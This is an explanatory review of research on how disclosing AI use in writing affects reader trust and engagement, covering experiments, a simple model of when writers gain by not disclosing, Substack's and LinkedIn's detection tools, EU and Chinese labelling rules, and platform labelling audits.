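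The differences are less certain than they appear in the table. Detailed disclosure reliably lowered trust only for lifestyle articles, which scored 9.18 with it and 9.94 with no disclosure. Subscriptions were reliably lower only when the detailed disclosure described heavy AI use, in which case 22% of readers (four of 18) would subscribe. Everyone read the undisclosed articles first, so tiredness or familiarity with the format may also explain some of the decline.

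A bigger problem is that the detailed disclosures were not just longer but also described more AI use. For a lightly edited article, the short version mentioned only an extra layer of editing with an AI tool, while the detailed version listed help with structure, language and fact-checking. Readers may have reacted to the additional tasks, so a fair test would keep the AI's role the same and change only the length. The detailed version also included an assurance that a journalist had reviewed the article and an address for reporting errors, but these did not prevent the decline.

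Most readers (22 of 34) said they preferred the detailed version anyway. Many suggested a short label that opens into a longer explanation for anyone who wants it. The study didn't test such a label, but it would probably work much like the one-line disclosure for most readers, because few people click for more. Readers can miss even a prominent disclosure. Prajod and colleagues put theirs above the article and told participants to read it, but still had to exclude six of the 40 for missing it at least once.

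A short label has to be clear, though. *The paradox of AI content labeling* (Gong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports two online experiments in which 760 people viewed mock-ups of TikTok and the Chinese video site Bilibili with a clear AI label, an ambiguous one or none. Ambiguous labels made people more inclined to avoid the content than clear labels or no label did. A mediation analysis suggests that the reason is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting information. When footage looks ordinary but its label hints at AI, viewers may find it easier to scroll past than to work out what is real.

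With text, vague disclosure may do harm in another way, by leading readers to assume the worst. Altay and Gilardi found that people who saw an undefined AI label on a headline assumed full automation. The one-line disclosures that did no harm in Prajod and colleagues' study avoided that impression by describing AI's role as limited, or at least as help.

### Famous and unknown authors

Disclosing AI use might hurt a well-known author less than an unknown one, because readers already have reasons to respect the work. Or it might hurt a well-known author more, because a famous author's reputation rests on originality. Carnevale (2026), in *Artists and writers are often hesitant to disclose they've collaborated with AI*, describes an experiment conducted with Anand Benegal and Lynne Vincent that tested both ideas. Participants heard the same short piece of video game music, attributed either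 to Hans Zimmer, the Oscar-winning film composer, or to a first-year music student. The researchers told some participants that the composer had worked "in collaboration with AI technology".

Disclosure damaged both composers' reputations. Zimmer's fame helped only in that participants assumed he had relied less on the AI than the student had. If people object only to how much the AI did, this assumption should have protected him, but it didn't. FIU's *AI may boost productivity* (2026), a release from Carnevale's university, reports that Zimmer has said he wouldn't use AI to compose. Some listeners may have known this and found the disclosure jarring, so a writer who has never taken a position on AI could fare a little better.

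The second experiment concerned an employee at an advertising agency with a strong reputation for creativity. The employee said one of three things about AI or didn't mention it.

| What the employee said | Effect on the employee's reputation |
|---|---|
| Used AI for creative work | Clear damage |
| Used AI only for administrative tasks, such as scheduling | Slightly less damage |
| Avoided AI, because creativity should come from one's own thoughts and experiences | No better than saying nothing |

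Neither authenticity nor effort easily explains the result for administrative tasks. Using AI to schedule a meeting doesn't detract from the ideas in an advertisement, and it leaves more time to develop them. Either people stigmatise AI use in general, which would fit the legitimacy explanation, or they suspect that anyone who admits to a little AI use is hiding more.

Saying that no AI was used probably didn't help the employee because people had already assumed the work was human. Zhu and Molnar found the same assumption among readers of everyday messages. The disclaimer in Carnevale's experiment also included a short moralising remark about where creativity should come from, which may have put some people off. A plain "written without AI" might do better, especially on a platform such as LinkedIn, where readers have more reason to be suspicious.

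### The author's race and gender

If readers penalised some groups of authors more than others for disclosing AI use, a disclosure rule would be unfair as well as harmful to authors. Cheong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Transparency?*, gave 1,970 people the same human-written health news article. They varied the author's photo, name, pronouns and biography to suggest an Asian, Black or White author who was a man, a woman or non-binary. Half of the 18 versions included a statement that AI tools had assisted with the article.

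The statement lowered readers' ratings by less than 0.15 points on a 7-point scale, about as much as in other news experiments. The penalty did not differ reliably by the author's race or gender. This fits Kadoma and colleagues' hiring experiments, in which any group's disadvantage came from attracting more suspicion of AI use.

But the study could easily have missed a real difference. The average penalty was only narrowly significant (p = 0.021), and comparing the penalties for two races is about two and a half times less precise, because it uses only two-thirds of the readers and subtracts one penalty from another. If readers had penalised Black authors twice as heavily as White ones, the experiment would have had only about a one-in-six chance of detecting it. About a fifth of the readers also misremembered whether the article carried an AI disclosure, which makes any effect look smaller.

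Cheong and colleagues gave the same task to two AI models, since employers and publishers increasingly use software to screen writing. Both models scored the article lower when it disclosed AI use, by 0.11 and 0.13 points. Without the disclosure, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini gave higher scores to Black authors than to Asian ones, and Qwen2.5, a small Chinese model, gave higher scores to women than to men. These gaps largely disappeared when the article disclosed AI use, so the groups that had scored higher lost the most from disclosure. Both models are old, and newer ones may behave differently.

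### Which changes have worked

No change to a disclosure has reliably removed the penalty across different kinds of writing, but a few have reduced it or removed it in one setting. Naming a particular editing tool did so for videos and images, and defining the label to mean that AI had only helped a journalist did so for headlines (Altay and Gilardi). In Toff and Simon's study, listing an article's sources recovered most of the lost trust in the news publisher. Signing a message as the AI, or giving a reason for using AI that people approve of, reduced the penalty but didn't remove it.

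Other changes made little or no difference. Trust still fell when people said that AI had only proofread their work, when they said that a human had reviewed it, and when disclosure was compulsory. A longer explanation did no better than a single line and possibly did worse. People who said they hadn't used AI were trusted no more than people who didn't mention it.

The failures are hard to reconcile with the successes, because "AI only proofread this" conveys nearly the same thing as Altay and Gilardi's definition. One difference is that their definition came from the researchers, whom participants had little reason to doubt. In Schilke and Reimann's experiments, the reassurance came from the person who had used the AI, and readers had to take that person's word for it just when the disclosure had lowered their trust. A list of sources differs from both because readers can check it themselves.

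If this is right, a disclosure should work better when it gives readers something they can verify, such as an earlier draft or a record of edits, than when it only reassures them. The existing experiments can't confirm this because they also differ in what people judged, a headline in one and a person's trustworthiness in the other. A direct test would give readers the same statement about AI's role, from the same author, with and without a way to check it.

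## Do writers have a reason to disclose?

A writer who has used AI can disclose it and accept the penalty from readers, or say nothing and hope they don't find out. If writers care only about how readers respond, they have a reason to disclose only when discovery is likely or damaging enough to outweigh that penalty. Researchers have measured the penalty many times but have hardly measured how often readers discover undisclosed AI use.

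### What readers say and how they react

In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox*, Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins of Macquarie University compared what people say about disclosure with how they react to AI use. Their 547 participants each read a work email or a social media post in which someone called JT argued for remote work. The researchers then told them that JT had written it alone, that JT had used an AI tool to help, or that AI had written it without JT's oversight. Participants rated JT's trustworthiness from 1 to 7.

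| Who wrote the text | Social media post | Work email |
|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.59 | 5.53 |
| JT with AI help | 4.80 | 5.38 |
| AI alone | 4.15 | 4.11 |

AI help lowered trust in JT by 0.79 points on social media. In the email it lowered trust by only 0.15 points, which could easily be chance. Having AI write the whole text lowered trust in JT by about 1.4 points in both settings.

Participants then answered general questions rather than questions about JT. They rated the importance of disclosing AI help at 5.40 out of 7, where 4 was neutral. The researchers had predicted that people would expect a disclosure to make them think worse of a text, but the average answer was 4.17, slightly on the positive side of neutral. Sahebi and colleagues call it a "disclosure paradox" that people want disclosure and expect it not to affect their judgement, but mark down writers who have used AI. The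 researchers warn that people may want everyone else to disclose while keeping quiet about their own use.

People can want disclosure and still penalise AI use. Someone buying a used car wants to know whether it has been in a crash because they would pay less for it if it had. Surprisingly, people sometimes predict their own reactions badly. Participants were asked about someone who had used AI to help write a text. Their prediction was about right for the work email, where AI help made almost no difference, but wrong for the social media post.

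The experiment also didn't test how readers respond when a writer admits using AI, because the researchers, not JT, revealed it. Readers had no reason to credit JT with candour or to blame JT for hiding anything. Sahebi and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the paradox by comparing general attitudes with ratings of JT.

In each of the two AI groups, about one reader in six did not take in the information and said moments later that a human had written the text. The researchers left these readers out of the main analysis, but including them gave the same results.

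### When silence pays

A simple model shows how strong the incentive to stay silent could be. Suppose that disclosing AI use costs a writer a share D of a post's engagement. Staying silent costs nothing unless readers find out, in which case the writer loses a larger share L. If the chance of discovery is p, silence costs p × L on average, so it pays when

p × L < D, or p < D / L.

The TikTok study by Carney and colleagues suggests that D, the engagement lost by disclosing, is about 7%. Nobody has measured L, the engagement lost when undisclosed AI use is discovered, but Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell further when a third party revealed the AI use than when people disclosed it themselves. If L is 30%, the threshold is 0.07 ÷ 0.30, or about 23%. Writers would then keep more engagement by not disclosing, unless readers discovered the AI use at least once in every four or five posts.

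Because the 30% is an assumption and the 7% comes from videos and images, the table shows the threshold for other values.

| Loss if readers find out | Disclosure costs 2% | Disclosure costs 7% | Disclosure costs 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 70% | Silence always pays |
| 30% | 7% | 23% | 50% |
| 60% | 3% | 12% | 25% |

For a single piece of text, the chance of discovery is probably below most of these thresholds. Readers in Zhu and Molnar's study rarely wondered whether a chatbot had written a message, and Wu and colleagues found that undisclosed AI writing on LinkedIn was associated with slightly more engagement.

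The model leaves out several things that matter to writers, such as honesty, which many people value for itself. If a writer would give up 3% of a post's engagement to have a clear conscience, the effective loss from disclosure is 4%, and the threshold falls to 13%. A writer who would give up 7% or more should disclose even with no risk of discovery.

Writers with regular readers also have more to lose than the model implies. Suppose each undisclosed post has a 1% chance of discovery, and discovery reduces engagement by 30% on that post and every later one. The chance that readers have found out by post k is 1 − 0.99ᵏ. Over the first 20 posts, the expected loss from not disclosing averages about 3% per post, well below 7%. The average exceeds 7% from the 55th post. A weekly newsletter would reach that point in just over a year, while someone who posts occasionally to strangers might never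 reach it.

The model also leaves out writers who don't use AI but can lose readers when falsely accused of it. They have nothing to disclose, and Carnevale's experiment suggests that denying AI use doesn't help. False accusations may also help writers who hide their AI use, because readers who learn that many accusations are wrong may take all of them less seriously, which lowers L.

### Substack's scan button

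In July 2026, the newsletter platform Substack made AI-written text easier to discover by letting readers check posts with Pangram's detector. According to Axios' *Substack bets readers want to pay for content written by humans*, the scan works on posts, notes and comments of more than 100 words published after 21 July. Writers can scan their own drafts, report results they think are wrong, and add a "How I make this" statement explaining whether and how they use AI.

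Substack's chief executive, Chris Best, announced the scan in a post called "Against Claudefishing", his term for misleading readers into giving their attention to text that no person thought about. He said the problem was a mismatch between what readers expect and what they get, not AI itself. The Next Web's *Substack adds AI detection to fight 'Claudefishing'* notes that Substack admits the tool can't tell how much care went into a text.

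The scan probably adds little to the risk of discovery, because only the person who asks for a result sees it. That could change if a reader posts the result in the comments.

The statement changes the calculation more than the scan does. According to the newsletter Late to the Future, it appears whenever someone scans the writer's work, so mostly readers who were already suspicious see it. With the earlier values of D and L, a truthful statement reduces engagement among readers who scan by 7%, while silence reduces it by 30% whenever the detector catches the AI. Whatever share of readers scan, silence is better only if the detector misses AI use more than about 77% of the time. CJR's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* (2026) quotes a University of Chicago study that found almost no errors on medium-length and long passages. A writer whose posts are mostly AI-generated is therefore better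 off writing the statement, assuming that suspicious readers react like the people in the experiments.

But writers can avoid being flagged without disclosing. They can turn off detection for a post, in which case readers see "AI detection unavailable", or scan a draft and edit it until it passes. Mor Naaman, who co-authored the hiring experiments, told reporters that he considers detection a losing battle for this reason, according to The Next Web. The button may therefore catch careless writers more often than determined ones.

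### Writers who fear a false result

Many Substack writers objected to the scan. In 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a 'Witch Hunt'*, the ghostwriter Alice Lemee argues that a single false accusation can ruin a writer's reputation almost permanently. Sam Illingworth, a professor who writes about AI, worries about false results for neurodivergent writers and those whose first language isn't English. He prefers the "How I make this" statement because it invites a conversation. Substack replied that the tools do not affect which posts it recommends and are not meant to penalise AI-assisted writing, and that writers can remove scans they believe are mistaken.

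In *I Analyzed 693 Comments on Substack's AI Detection Post*, the Substack writer helmur used AI to sort the replies to a follow-up post from Substack. The 20 most-liked comments were all critical. In 27 comments, writers described testing a detector, and most reported wrong or inconsistent results. One said that swapping a colon for a semicolon changed an essay's result from 100% AI to 100% human. Thirteen people said that detectors had flagged texts older than generative AI, including blog posts from 2013.

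These reports can't show how often the detector is wrong, because writers whose work passes have less reason to comment, and some commenters had used other detectors. They do show that some writers have run into errors that an average error rate doesn't reveal.

At Pangram's claimed error rate of one human text in 10,000, a writer with 100 posts has about a 1% chance of ever getting a false result. At the 1% error rate of the open version that Pew used, the chance would be 63%, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63. Both figures assume that errors are random. They probably depend on style, so most writers would never get a false result and a few would get them repeatedly.

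There is little evidence on who those few might be. According to the newsletter Tech Trenches, a 2023 study found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of essays by non-native English writers but almost none by native speakers. Pangram was not among the seven. When researchers at Vrije Universiteit Brussel tested it on 40 long academic papers by non-native writers in 2026, it flagged none. But a detector that wrongly flags 7% of such papers would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of the 40. Short posts give a detector much less text to analyse, and Tech Trenches says nobody has run the same test on them.

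Readers can also misread a correct result. Pangram's current model scores text in segments of roughly 150 to 350 words, according to the company. If a model wrote 50 words of a 200-word note, the detector may label the whole note AI, so a text that a person mostly wrote can score 100% AI. The critic Freddie deBoer found that one 300-word section of an old essay of his scored 100% AI, while the full 5,000-word essay scored 100% human.

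An accusation of AI use can do harm with or without detection software. Tech Trenches describes an experiment in which Haoran Chu and colleagues showed 644 Americans fictional college applications. Readers were more likely to suspect international students of using AI, especially when their writing had features people associate with AI. They also thought less of the competence and morality of applicants they suspected. As in Kadoma and colleagues' hiring experiments, the dislike may have come before the suspicion. But if a detector wrongly flags the same people whom readers already suspect, its results will seem to confirm the readers' prejudice.

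### LinkedIn's "seems like AI slop" button

LinkedIn's button relies on readers' impressions of a post. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button*, reports that the company wants to use the clicks to help tune its models, since slop is hard to define. When it added the button, LinkedIn replaced its AI post-enhancement tool with one that only proofreads.

LinkedIn accepts some AI use. In May, its vice-president of product, Laura Lorenzetti, wrote "It's OK to use AI to help you write", according to PYMNTS's *LinkedIn Is Done Hosting Content Nobody Wrote*. The company does not remove posts it considers slop, but tries to stop them spreading beyond the author's immediate network. Engadget's *LinkedIn says its AI slop button is working* reports that LinkedIn now tells authors privately when readers have flagged a post. LinkedIn says it has safeguards against people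 using the button to target others unfairly.

The company has not explained how its classifiers work, according to TechSpot, so authors can't tell whether admitting to AI use would help or hurt a post's reach. If the software responds only to how a post reads, a bland post loses the same reach whether or not its author discloses AI use. Authors would then have a reason to make their posts sound less like a chatbot's, but no reason to disclose.

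Authors also don't know how likely the software is to restrict a post that isn't slop. LinkedIn claims 94% accuracy in early tests but has published nothing on false positives, according to The Next Web. Suppose the software correctly classifies 94% of slop and 94% of other posts, and one post in five is slop. Out of 1,000 posts, it would restrict 188 of the 200 slop posts and wrongly restrict 48 of the other 800. About a fifth of the 236 restricted posts would not be slop.

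### Whether the tools have changed reading habits

No published data yet show that either tool has changed what people read or how they respond. Substack has not released figures on how many readers scan posts or whether they then unsubscribe. Tech Trenches found no published evidence that detection had reduced the amount of AI text. The only signs of change on Substack come from writers. In the comments that helmur analysed, a novelist was delaying publication for fear of the scan, a retired journalist had decided not to start a newsletter, and others were checking every draft before publishing.

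LinkedIn's figure of 40% fewer views on slop doesn't show that readers changed their behaviour either. TechSpot points out that it covers only posts LinkedIn had classified as slop, and that the company updated its classifiers as well as adding the button. If the updates changed which posts count as slop, the before and after figures may describe different kinds of post. LinkedIn also decides how widely to show a post, so a fall in views mostly reflects the company's choices.

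### What the law requires for text

A legal duty to disclose could give writers more reason to do so, because those who were discovered would risk a fine as well as lost engagement. If the fine were worth another 30% of engagement to the writer, the threshold would fall from 23% to 12%. But most writers in the European Union have no such duty.

*When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) explains that, under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or manipulate text must disclose this if they publish the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. The rule exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. It also exempts people who use AI for personal purposes. Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, with four months' grace for AI systems already on the market.

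The table applies that summary to some typical cases.

| Text | Duty to disclose AI use? |
|---|---|
| Election news that a company's website generates and publishes unchecked | Yes |
| A newspaper article that AI drafted and an editor reviewed and takes responsibility for | No |
| A hobbyist's AI-written blog about local politics | No, because the use is personal |
| A consultant's AI-written LinkedIn post with career tips | Probably not, because the subject is hardly a matter of public interest |
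| An AI-written novel | No, because it doesn't aim to inform the public |

The exception lets publishers legally avoid the disclosure penalty by having an editor check AI text before publication. It could also change what a label means. If publishers label only text that nobody has checked, readers who assume that labelled news is fully automated, as those in Altay and Gilardi's study did, will usually be right. Publishers who voluntarily label reviewed articles would then suffer because readers wrongly assume those articles are fully automated too.

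A draft code of practice from March 2026 tries to separate these cases with two icons. "AI generated" would mark content that AI made entirely, apart from prompting, and "AI modified" would mark human work that AI has partly altered. Sekwenz notes that it is still hard to tell where minor AI assistance, which needs no label, ends.

The AI Act also requires companies that provide generative AI to put machine-readable marks in its output. These marks could eventually matter more to writers than the visible labels, because a platform that reads them wouldn't need to guess from style. CJR reports that Anthropic's Claude now watermarks the text it writes with a hidden signal that software can detect. A person's own writing would not carry this signal, so checking for watermarks should lead to few false accusations. But people can often remove watermarks, and a check would miss text from models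 that don't add them.

China's rules cover text more broadly. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Identification of AI-Generated and Synthetic Content* took effect in September 2025. They require AI services to add visible labels to text, images, audio and video, and to put hidden marks in the file data. Users who post AI content must declare it, whether or not it concerns matters of public interest. A Chinese writer who doesn't disclose AI use therefore risks breaking the rules in many cases where a European writer would not.

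### How platforms label AI content in practice

A duty to disclose gives writers a strong incentive only if someone enforces it, and the best recent evidence on enforcement comes from images and video. In *Drowning in AI Slop* (September 2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues audited Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They collected 10,722 posts and closely examined 500 for deepfakes, meaning realistic AI-generated or altered content that could pass as authentic.

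Researchers found 43 deepfakes among posts about sensitive subjects such as war, floods and politics. Only 14 (33%) carried one of the platform's AI labels. The deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The sample is small, and the researchers counted content as AI only when the signs were clear, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

They also tested automatic labelling by uploading realistic images and videos from ten AI tools without declaring that AI had made them, then checking a day later which uploads had labels. Most of the files contained machine-readable signs of their origin.

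| Platform | Uploads | Labelled automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 17 | 14 (82%) |
| YouTube | 8 | 5 (63%) |
| TikTok | 17 | 10 (59%) |
| X | 17 | 7 (41%) |
| Total | 59 | 36 (61%) |

These files came straight from the tools, so the rates would be lower for people who strip out the marks first. The platforms also removed many of the marks after upload, which makes it harder for the next platform to recognise the same file.

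All four rates are well above the 23% threshold, but that doesn't mean creators should disclose, because the threshold assumed that being discovered hurts a creator much more than admitting to AI use. If an automatic label reduces likes by the same 7% as a voluntary one, a creator who stays silent loses those likes only when the platform applies a label, while one who discloses always loses them. Automatic labelling gives creators a reason to disclose only if viewers or platforms favour those who label their own work. TikTok and Instagram do show who applied a label, but nobody has tested whether viewers use that information.

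Labelling is also a small part of what platforms report doing about synthetic media. EU law requires them to submit their moderation decisions to a public database. Sekwenz counted about 153 million entries filed under synthetic media up to April 2026, of which 85% were removals, 12% reduced a post's visibility and less than 1% were labels. Platforms may apply many labels that they don't report, and the entries don't prove that they acted because the content was synthetic. A creator who reads these figures could still conclude that disclosing AI use risks a harsher response than a label.
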